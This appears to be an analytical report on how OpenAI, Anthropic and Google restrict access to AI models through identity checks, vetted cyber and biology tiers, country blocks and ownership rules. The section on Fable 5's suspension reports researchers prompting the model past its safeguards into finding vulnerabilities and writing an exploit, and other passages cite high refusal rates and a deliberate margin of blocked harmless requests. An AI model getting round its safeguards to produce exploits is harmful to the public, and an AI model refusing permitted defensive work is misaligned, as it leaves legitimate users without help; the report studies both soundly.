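OpenAI's rule against overriding results is understandable, because a fraudster could persuade a support agent to reverse a refusal, and a detailed explanation of the refusal would help with the next attempt. But the rule also leaves no obvious remedy when the software makes a mistake. OpenAI could protect its criteria and still let a different person look again at a blurred licence. Anthropic is more generous, at least on paper. It allows several attempts and then offers a help form, and its staff can look at the records to decide an appeal.

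Small firms suffer most from an unexplained refusal because large customers generally have an account manager to call. A solo developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* wrote that having neither leverage nor a personal contact at OpenAI left them at the company's mercy, and that OpenAI had put them in "risk mgmt mode". The developer responded by lining up alternatives, even though this took time and energy. If many others did the same, OpenAI would lose customers it did not want to exclude, but nobody has published a count of developers who have done so.

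### Persona and the data it holds

Many people worry more about Persona's role than about the check itself. Persona runs Claude's identity checks and also supplies biometric age verification for ChatGPT and facial age estimation for the games platform Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. One vendor therefore handles faces and documents for several very large services, and a serious breach there would affect them all. People whose face data is stolen can't change their faces as they would a password. ID Tech Wire notes that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has described this concentration of identity data with vendors as a systemic concern.

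The nearest thing to a security incident involves Persona's software. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, reported that about 2,500 Persona files had been accessible on a server authorised for US government use, without detailing how sensitive they were. Biometric Update describes the material as front-end code, the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser. Such code can reveal how a service works and what it checks for, but it doesn't normally contain the documents people have uploaded, so this evidence doesn't show that Persona leaked anyone's passport.

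Users have also objected to one of Persona's investors, Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. The firm has also invested in Anthropic. Users of the chat platform Discord had raised the same objection when it used Persona for age checks, and Discord later dropped Persona. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied at the time that Thiel "is not on our board, does not advise us" and has no part in its operations. This objection is weaker than the one about concentration, because an investor's politics are little evidence of how a company stores passports.

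Persona's contract with each client determines what it may do with the data. Some forum users interpret Persona's general privacy policy as allowing it to pass personal data to service providers, who could then sell it. Anthropic says that it, not Persona, sets the rules on use and retention. It promises not to train models on identity data, share it for marketing, or copy the images onto its own systems. Persona holds the encrypted images, and Anthropic views them through Persona's platform when it needs to.

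Anthropic loosened some of this wording over the summer of 2026. In June it wrote that the data would stay between the user, Persona and Anthropic, apart from valid legal demands. By the end of August it had replaced "Persona" in that sentence with "our fraud prevention partners", without naming the others. It had also removed a sentence saying that Persona had to delete the data in line with Anthropic's retention limits and the law, though it may have kept that obligation in the contract. Anthropic still wrote that it decides how long the data is kept, but gave no period in either version of the page. It also says that it uses verification data only to confirm who somebody is, which is hard to reconcile with allowing its partners to use the same data to prevent fraud.

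OpenAI has published less. Its current verification page doesn't include a retention period or the vendor's name. One forum user argued that the 2025 check broke an Oregon law on scanning driving licences. As the user quoted it, the law lets a business scan a licence to confirm the identity of someone paying by a method other than cash, but not store the information it collects that way. A court would have to decide whether photographing a licence for Persona counts as scanning it.

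Hanson (2026), in *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures*, reported on 17 November that a proposed class action against Anthropic under Illinois's biometric privacy act had moved to a federal court in California. The suit claims that Anthropic made users submit to face scans without telling them in writing, as the act requires, how long it would keep the data or when it would destroy it. According to *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav that relays MediaPost's reporting, the plaintiff says Anthropic demanded a driving licence before it would restore his account, then used his device's camera to photograph him. No suit against Persona over these checks has come to light.

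The missing retention period is the strongest part of the claim. Anthropic's help page gives none and, according to the complaint, neither does the July privacy policy. Anthropic may still be able to show that it gave notice elsewhere, for instance on a screen during the check. It will have more trouble arguing that no biometric data was involved, since it lists "facial geometry templates" in its policy among the data it collects and acknowledges there that some jurisdictions may count them as biometric. The xAI case differs on this point because the plaintiff has to persuade a court that Grok derives a face scan from an ordinary photograph.

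The sums at stake depend on how many people Anthropic checked. Illinois allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If 10,000 residents had each suffered one violation, Anthropic would owe between $10 million and $50 million. The 10,000 is hypothetical, and Anthropic's description of a small subset of users suggests a lower number.

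## Vetted access to cyber and biology capabilities

Customers who pass an identity check still can't use everything a developer has built. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some kinds of help with cybersecurity and biology only to customers who pass a further review.

They do this because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, need the same exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) as criminals. A request doesn't show whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, so developers set their classifiers to block doubtful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a further "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company also blocks. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

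Much of the burden of this caution falls on defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. Vetted access eases this burden because the developer can use what it knows about the customer to judge whether a request is legitimate when the request itself doesn't make that clear.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

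OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue removes many of the classifiers that screen requests to OpenAI's general models, but the models themselves can still refuse requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

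OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with requests for help with advanced tasks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0 percent. This was an internal test of willingness, and it left out most of the defensive work that Blue is meant for, such as responding to a break-in. Results on OpenAI's four tests of skill were mixed, so Red customers mostly gain a model that agrees to do the work. The cyber model beat Sol on one test of turning known flaws into exploits and on a test of finding unknown flaws. Sol did better on a harder exploit test under its standard settings, and on a test of finding flaws and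 writing reports about them.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan and to secure their account with a physical security key. They then go through an identity check, which Persona runs, according to Biometric Update. The check also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI asks about their security work and weighs, among other things, their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion loose enough to justify almost any decision. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

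Approved organisations accept stricter terms than ordinary customers. Under OpenAI's contract, they may give access only to their own staff, must report suspected unauthorised use immediately, and must cover third-party claims if someone misuses their credentials, without the usual limit on liability. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator has to switch them on for particular staff or internal projects. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved network addresses. These restrictions make a shared or stolen key less useful.

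OpenAI's controls on Daybreak users include monitoring, but the company has published little about how closely it watches them. Anthropic is more explicit about its equivalent programme, which requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first time it had given a model that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). By this it meant that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model generally but to offer its advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers and then to Blue customers. According to Fortune (2026), it declined to name the organisations it had chosen,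 so outsiders can't judge the selection.

In late November, Red customers had reduced refusals on Astra, while Blue customers still had the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI said it was working on extending the reduced refusals to Blue.

OpenAI also restricts some accounts more than the general public because it considers them higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from them, and OpenAI's monitoring covers more of the surrounding context. OpenAI doesn't explain how it identifies these accounts.

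The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* noted that OpenAI delayed Astra only three days before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. The decisions are consistent under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical. But the article's main criticism is that the framework covers how capable a model is and not who may use it. That is a real gap, because OpenAI has defined in some detail what makes a model too dangerous for ordinary release but has defined a trustworthy customer much more vaguely.

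### Anthropic's paired models

Anthropic releases the same model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted customers. When Fable's classifiers detect a restricted request, they pass it to a less capable Opus model.

This arrangement lets Anthropic move the line between public and restricted uses by changing its safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that ordinary users could now search for software vulnerabilities with Fable, though requests to write exploits would still go to Opus. The drawback is that the public product contains the dangerous ability, and somebody may get around the safeguards.

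Anthropic first offered Mythos in April through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that secure critical software. In October it extended Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications and now has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work on several general models, but not with Astra's reduced refusals |
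| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, penetration testing and exploit development |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids, after a joint review with the US government |

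Anthropic requires much stronger evidence for Red Team Access than a passport. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent client work. Such a record takes years to build, and much of it is in registers the applicant doesn't control, so a new shell company would struggle to qualify. The security requirements are weaker evidence, because Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they meet them. It can enforce some, such as limits on API keys, but it can't easily verify whether a firm ran background checks on its staff.

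Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft go through Anthropic's review too.

Anthropic also offers Mythos's results without access to the model. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and other security companies are building Mythos into their own tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because the user can't prompt the model to write an exploit. This approach works for routine scanning but is little use to penetration testers, whose job is to write exploits.

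### Biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it had found that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that classifiers struggle with biology because legitimate research can resemble dangerous work. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

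In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and by the company's own measurement this cut the number of biology requests that Fable sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The change mostly helped people with questions about their health or coursework. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional researchers couldn't use it for drug development.

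Anthropic and the US government set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes Mythos's biology safeguards and leaves the others in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September. Approval covers one field at a time, so a security firm approved for the highest cyber tier still faces the ordinary biology restrictions.

OpenAI's biology programmes are designed for institutions. OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and expects their research to fit their institution's mission. Another programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, accepts only select institutions that already have a service agreement, and considers their biosafety and security controls. Independent security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue, but these biology programmes offer no equivalent for independent biologists.

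### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it withdrew Fable 5 from all its users.

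To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind every request. Its existing identity checks would not have provided this. It had checked only some users, and it accepts driving licences, which often don't show citizenship. API customers are also usually organisations, whose staff and users may come from many countries.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the classifier also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

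Anthropic argues that the danger was small. It tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says they could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension denied foreign attackers very little. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June, before it lifted the block on Fable. Fortune (2026) took the continued block as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology broadly available. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so it is the more dangerous version if misused, but Anthropic knew who was using it. The order of release suggests that the government trusted a list of known customers more than Fable's classifiers.

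### The case for defenders first

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect attackers to have equally capable models before long. Defenders who get such models first can find and fix flaws in the meantime. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, but a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, so a few defenders can protect many people. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed it after OpenAI reported it.

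The benefit depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reported that by November the company's open-source security project had identified 1,885 issues in 65 software projects and produced 661 patches, of which 458 had been accepted. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues. Some of the issues may be duplicates or false alarms, and the count doesn't show how many needed a restricted model to find. Even so, the figures suggest that finding flaws is now easier than fixing them, and that a head start is worth less if volunteer maintainers can't keep up. To help, Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits and OpenAI $1 billion in subsidised access.

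The argument is weaker in biology. Early access may help researchers develop a vaccine or treatment, but testing one and giving it to people takes far longer than updating a browser.

### Who gets chosen

Developers decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a "new power center" in an industry where companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists the already large companies Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among those with partner access.

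Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security while deciding whether other security companies may build products on Mythos. It doesn't yet approve any outside product that lets customers prompt the model. There are good safety reasons for that rule, but it also limits what Anthropic's competitors can sell. The conflict is less serious for basic defensive work, since individuals can apply for access and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

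Applicants outside countries friendly to the United States have had fewer opportunities to get access. Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, bringing the total to about 200, and said the new ones were in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 countries with close American ties, including India, Japan and South Korea but none in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only American organisations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on admitting others. People in excluded countries still benefit from fixes to common software such as Chrome, but they get much less help with software that only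 their own hospitals or power companies use.

Neither company's programme page gives the number of applications, refusals or removals for misuse. In April, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but those figures are the intended scale, not a count of approvals. Anthropic says only that high demand has pushed its Red Team reviews past their two-week target.

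Individual complaints suggest that the decisions aren't always consistent. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user who had held Blue access for more than a month lost it because of the fault for which OpenAI apologised. The user applied again and was found ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't restore the earlier result. Unless OpenAI tightened its criteria in between, one of the two decisions was wrong. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days with better evidence.

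Attackers may also try to steal approved accounts. OpenAI told members that it was requiring hardware keys because their access could make them "more attractive targets for threat actors", according to an email one member posted on Bubbles. It set a deadline of 1 September, later extended to 1 October for existing members. Hardware keys stop most phishing, because a thief who learns the password still can't log in. They offer much less protection if an attacker has taken over the member's computer, and none if the member was dishonest from the start. Anthropic tries to limit those risks for its offensive tiers by requiring company-controlled devices and capping the number of users. It also bans long-lived API keys, so a stolen credential soon stops working.

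## Blocking countries

Most people whom developers turn away never reach such a review, because they live in a country where the developer doesn't sell. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of supported countries and territories. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate list of excluded places, so customers have to check whether theirs is missing from the supported list.

### Three lists

Mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea are absent from OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, which covers its API, from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, and from Google's list for the Gemini API and AI Studio, its web tool for developers. All three lists include Taiwan. Google's list is otherwise broad, and includes Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island.

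The companies differ on other countries. Only Google supports Venezuela, and only OpenAI supports Afghanistan and Myanmar. OpenAI and Google serve Ethiopia, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, but Anthropic does not. All three are subject to the same American sanctions, so these differences must come at least partly from their own judgements about risk and cost.

The bans also cover customers who pass access on to people in blocked countries. OpenAI prohibits both using its services and "offering access" to them in unsupported places, so a German firm could lose its account for letting people in Russia use a product built on the API. Anthropic requires both its business customers and their users to follow its Supported Regions Policy.

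### What sanctions require

The law explains gaps in access more clearly for Iran and North Korea than for other countries. The United States has long barred American companies from supplying most services to either country without a licence. The Day After AI's blog post *Gemini 2.5 Pro Access* gives this as the reason Google blocks Gemini there and in Syria and Cuba. The Treasury does allow some internet communication services for ordinary Iranians, but whether a chatbot would qualify is arguable, and a cautious company has little to gain from offering one to find out.

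Sanctions on Russia are extensive but fall short of a full embargo. They cover named people and organisations, and particular services. In 2024 the US Treasury banned supplying people in Russia with IT consultancy and with cloud services for certain business and design software. That ban could cover some of what a company builds on an API, but it seems unlikely to cover a student asking Claude about chemistry. Refusing everyone in Russia is therefore mostly the AI companies' choice, though a convenient one, since the big American card networks stopped serving Russian banks in 2022.

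The US has no general ban on selling ordinary software services to people in China or Hong Kong. The best evidence that these exclusions are voluntary comes from Google. It announced in March 2026 that it would open its Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong, according to Caixin's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). Google could hardly have done this if sanctions forbade it, yet it still leaves Hong Kong off the list of places where the Gemini API is available. It recommends that people outside the listed countries try the API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform.

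Companies need government approval to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China. An American developer that dropped its own restriction would still need that approval.

Anthropic doesn't say which of its stated reasons applies to which country. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested supplying China through an API for work such as drug development and energy production while restricting military uses, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of Claude account closures. Anthropic's country list has no such exception, perhaps because the company would then have to determine which Chinese customers were doing permitted work.

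### What each signal shows

A country rule depends on where the customer is. Developers can't observe this directly, so they have to infer it from the customer's internet connection, phone, bank or documents.

| Signal | What it shows | Location or nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where a connection enters the public internet | Location, but of a machine |
| Phone number | Which country's operator issued the number | Neither |
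| Payment card | Where the issuing bank is, and the billing address | Neither, though it often matches residence |
| Passport | Which state claims the holder as a citizen | Nationality |
| Residence permit | Which state has let the holder live there | Permitted residence when issued |
| Driving licence | Which authority licensed the driver, usually as a resident | Past residence |

Network addresses are particularly unreliable for locating API customers, because requests come from servers, which may be in another country. In *API Access Issue from Server in Hong Kong*, a post on Google's developer forum, Baptiste_Richetin described being in France and having Gemini refuse requests from a server in Hong Kong because of "user location". Similarly, Google told users in 2025 that it applied regional restrictions in Colab, its service for running code on Google's computers, according to where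 the Colab machine was, not where the user was.

Blocking by internet address can also let through people in blocked countries. A virtual private network (VPN) passes a person's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the developer sees that computer's address. Companies also use VPNs for ordinary security reasons, so blocking every VPN would shut out many legitimate customers.

OpenAI seems to keep some record of where a device has been. Its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may get an unsupported-country error even after returning home from a trip, and suggests clearing browser cookies.

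Phone numbers and payment cards are evidence of where their holder once dealt with a phone operator or a bank. In March 2025 Anthropic required Claude Pro subscribers to be "physically located" in a supported place and to log in with a phone number from one. The number was much easier to check than the location. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with methods from unsupported countries, and Anthropic tells customers whose cards fail to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin. A card is better evidence of location than a typed address, but emigrants often keep their old bank accounts.

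TMTPost reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's payment page had begun to offer UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and to accept China as a billing region. This may be meant for Chinese cardholders who live abroad. If so, Anthropic accepts that a Chinese card doesn't prove that the cardholder is in China.

Combining signals helps when they agree. When they conflict, the developer can't easily tell an immigrant from someone hiding their location, because both may have a passport from one country and a card, a phone number and a network address from another.

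### OpenAI's cut-off in July 2024

For years the country list had little effect. OpenAI didn't support China, but Chinese developers reached its API through servers and accounts abroad, and start-ups built products on it. In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed affected customers that from 9 July it would take further measures to block API traffic from unsupported regions. Those customers had about two weeks to find a replacement.

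Within days of the notice, the Chinese suppliers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, a start-up, were offering free usage or help with moving software to their own models. Several Chinese suppliers had designed their APIs to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so switching often took little programming, but developers still had to rewrite prompts and check that the answers were good enough. Other developers kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud or through transfer stations, the unauthorised resellers that serve unsupported regions.

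OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it blocked, and the suppliers' offers don't show how many developers accepted them. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, an AFP report from 2025, says that the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Both had released chatbots in 2023, before the cut-off, so it can't have started their work on models, though it probably sent them customers. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that the relevant Chinese groups were already choosing local technology.

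### The closures of 2026

Anthropic closed accounts in several waves in 2026. Most of the public complaints came from Claude subscribers rather than API customers. Nearly everything known about the closures comes from users' posts.

Inc. Russia reported that several hundred Russian users lost access in May, after complaints earlier in the spring. Another round of blocks began on 1 October. That day, Hong Kong users who had relied on VPNs for months found their accounts disabled, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited by Inc. Russia. Sobaka.ru's *Claude массово блокирует российских пользователей за использование VPN* reports that Anthropic's emails cited an internal review of suspicious signals and a breach of its usage policy. Some users who appealed posted that Anthropic had told them its refusal was final.

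Reports conflict on how the October wave of account closures affected Russian users. Inc. Russia wrote that it was hitting Russians en masse, including people who paid $200 a month and had used a single foreign network address for over a year. CNews looked for a flood of Russian complaints at the start of the month and didn't find one (*Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN*, 2026). At least a few cases are well documented, because managers at Yandex and Sber, two Russian companies that build their own AI, published their closure emails. Because they work for these companies, their cases are weak evidence of unfair treatment.

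Russians then began to report that Anthropic closed their accounts right after they verified their identity. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, described a man who said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa, used Claude Code for work, and lost his account as soon as he showed his Russian passport. Anthropic had charged him for another month two days earlier. Other Russians replied with similar stories from Armenia, which Anthropic also supports. In a second case, the man seems to have been in Russia, and his appeal failed.

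Chinese passport holders had mixed results with identity checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that one user passed a review on 31 October, then faced a second on 12 November and lost the account, while others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. Some Russians also passed, according to Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions successful checks with Russian driving licences. A blanket ban on Russian or Chinese documents therefore seems unlikely.

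They are also poor evidence of how much a passport matters. Anthropic tends to ask for documents when it already suspects an account, so the people it asks are more likely than others to lose their accounts, whatever passport they hold. A fair test would compare how often, say, Indian and Russian passport holders flagged for the same behaviour lose their accounts, and only Anthropic has that data.

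Anthropic has not publicly explained the closures. It had announced no new VPN policy when the October wave began, and by 12 November it had released no total for checks or closures, according to EconoTimes. The Insider sent Anthropic questions but had no answer when it published. Speaking more generally about its methods, Anthropic confirmed to Wired in June that it uses detection systems that change over time, including identity verification, and targets the proxy networks that supply access to Claude, according to TMTPost.

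The closest thing to a measure of how much revenue comes from people in unsupported countries is in Anthropic's IPO prospectus. TMTPost reports that about 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. TMTPost puts total revenue at about $33 billion, so that share would be worth $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. TMTPost assumes that Chinese users contributed much of it, but the figure covers every kind of breach, so it doesn't measure revenue from unsupported countries alone.

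Kommersant also quotes Yuri Brisov, a partner at Digital & Analogue Partners, who sees no Anthropic programme aimed at Russians. He thinks they are indirect victims of a wider campaign against disguised connections and irregular payments, which he links to the flotation. A wider campaign fits the mixed results better than a nationality ban does, but the link to the flotation is a guess.

### A Russian citizen in New Zealand

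The New Zealand case is the clearest test of the rule, if the man described his situation accurately. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. A new version of the Supported Regions Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* explains that the policy does not exclude people for Russian citizenship alone. A Russian who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude. Anthropic said on 8 October that the new version only clarified how it applied existing restrictions.

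His eligibility could depend on his employer. Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) points out that the policy excludes organisations registered or based in Russia wherever their staff work. He would therefore be ineligible to use Claude for a remote job at a company in Moscow, but eligible if he worked for a company in Auckland that Russians neither owned nor controlled. The Insider doesn't say who employed him, or whether he had recently connected from Russia.

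The document check can't settle either point. His passport would show that he was Russian, but not that he was in New Zealand. A reviewer with only the passport and some earlier sign of a Russian connection might reasonably but wrongly conclude that he was in Russia.

In April vc.ru's *Anthropic начала запрашивать паспорт в «некоторых сценариях» использования Claude* reported a stricter rule, under which users had to show either a passport from a country where Anthropic allows Claude or a driving licence. If Anthropic applied this rule to passports, the man could not have passed with his passport, even though Anthropic's terms allowed him to use the service. The later successes with Chinese passports suggest that Anthropic either didn't apply the rule or applied it inconsistently.

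He might have similar trouble with OpenAI's check for gated API models, which requires a document from a "supported country". If that means the countries on OpenAI's API list, his Russian passport would fail and a New Zealand driving licence would pass. But the API list has 188 entries, and OpenAI reportedly accepted documents from more than 200 countries in 2025, so the two lists were different at least then.

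### Nationality as a stand-in for residence

The fairness objection is that these customers followed the published rule and still lost their accounts, apparently because of a citizenship they didn't choose and can't quickly change. Some Russians abroad left because they oppose their government. Customers can't learn from the terms that their passport might count against them, and an unexplained closure gives them nothing specific to appeal. New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 generally forbids businesses from refusing services because of someone's national origins, which it defines to include nationality or citizenship. It is unclear how far the act would apply to an American company selling over the internet, or whether the man could prove that his passport was the reason.

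Developers can reply that residence is much harder to verify than nationality. A passport has a standard format and security features that software can check in seconds. Proof of residence may be a lease, a tax letter or an electricity bill, in any language. These documents are easier to forge and soon go out of date. Someone living in Russia who disguises their internet connection will also claim to live elsewhere. Among accounts that already look suspicious, a Russian passport makes it more likely that the user is in Russia.

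The number of mistakes this rule causes depends on who is in the flagged group. Suppose nine in ten flagged users with Russian passports are in Russia. If Anthropic closed all their accounts, it would exclude one eligible customer for every nine ineligible ones. It might accept that error rate for free chatbot accounts, but losing access is much more serious for someone whose job depends on Claude Code. The rule would also miss people in Moscow who verify with a second passport from a supported country.

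When residence is hard to verify, asking the customer for more evidence is better justified than closing the account without asking. Banks routinely request proof of address, and Anthropic could let flagged customers submit a residence permit or a local driving licence before it decides. Some forged documents would get through, but most people who had simply moved abroad could clear themselves.

One appeal suggests that Anthropic can also err in the customer's favour. mosregtoday.ru's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* relays the story of a user who said he worked from Russia through a VPN, showed his Russian passport and immediately lost his account. He appealed, and about three hours later Anthropic restored the account and refunded $78.97 of his subscription. Russia is an unsupported country, so if he was there, the terms didn't allow him to use Claude. If his story and the one from New Zealand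 are both accurate, and nothing else disqualified the man in New Zealand, Anthropic has both excluded an eligible user and readmitted an ineligible one.

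## Excluding companies by ownership

A company can operate in a supported country but be controlled from an unsupported one. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, may have a local address, bank card and staff, so it can pass every location check without deception. Its parent can decide what the subsidiary builds with a model and where the results go. In September 2025 Anthropic said that companies from China and other restricted regions were still using Claude through such subsidiaries, and it added an ownership rule to stop them.

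### The rule

Anthropic bars companies and organisations from using its products, wherever they operate, if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it doesn't offer those products. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic named only China in the announcement, but every place missing from its list of supported countries is an unsupported region, so Russian, Iranian and Hong Kong owners count too.

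A customer can work out whether it is over the 50 percent ownership line, but it is harder to predict whether Anthropic will consider it controlled from an unsupported region. That broader wording lets Anthropic refuse a company below the line. Anthropic tests owners by where they are headquartered. A test based only on where owners were incorporated would not have covered Alibaba, whose listed parent is a Cayman Islands company run from Hangzhou.

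Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the Supported Regions Policy that took effect in November 2026 with the May version and found the same list of countries. According to Meduza, the policy excludes any company in which individuals or organisations "from unsupported regions" hold a controlling stake, directly or through other companies. Vedomosti also describes the owners as individuals or companies. This definition of owners is wider than that of the 50 percent test in the 2025 announcement, which counted only companies, although the announcement's broader wording about control may already have covered individuals.

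It isn't clear when a person counts as being "from" an unsupported region. The Russian news site 72news (2026) paraphrases the policy as covering owners who are citizens of such countries. If that is right, a Russian who emigrated to New Zealand and owns 60 percent of a firm in Auckland couldn't use Claude at that firm, but could use it at a neighbour's firm. If residence counts instead, both firms are eligible. Anthropic says it worries that authoritarian governments can compel companies to cooperate. This fits the residence reading better, because a government has less power over someone who has left.

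### Counting indirect stakes

Suppose a company based in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore. The holding company owns 70 percent of an operating firm, also in Singapore, which wants to use Claude. Singaporean investors own the rest of both.

One way to measure the Shenzhen company's indirect stake in the operating firm is to multiply the ownership shares, which gives 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42 percent. By this measure the stake is below the threshold, so the firm may use Claude. The 42 percent is roughly the share of the firm's profits that would reach the Shenzhen company if each company paid out all its profits as dividends.

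Another way is to follow the majorities up the chain. The Shenzhen company has a majority in the holding company, so it can normally choose the directors, who decide how the holding company votes its 70 percent. Counted this way, the whole 70 percent belongs to the Shenzhen company, and Anthropic's rule excludes the firm.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published which method it uses. Its 2025 announcement gave no formula, and neither Meduza nor Vedomosti mentions one in its account of the 2026 policy. Following the majorities fits Anthropic's wording better, because the announcement is about control and the Shenzhen company can outvote everyone else at both levels. The US Treasury also follows majorities when it applies its sanctions rule. A cautious customer with this structure would assume it is ineligible.

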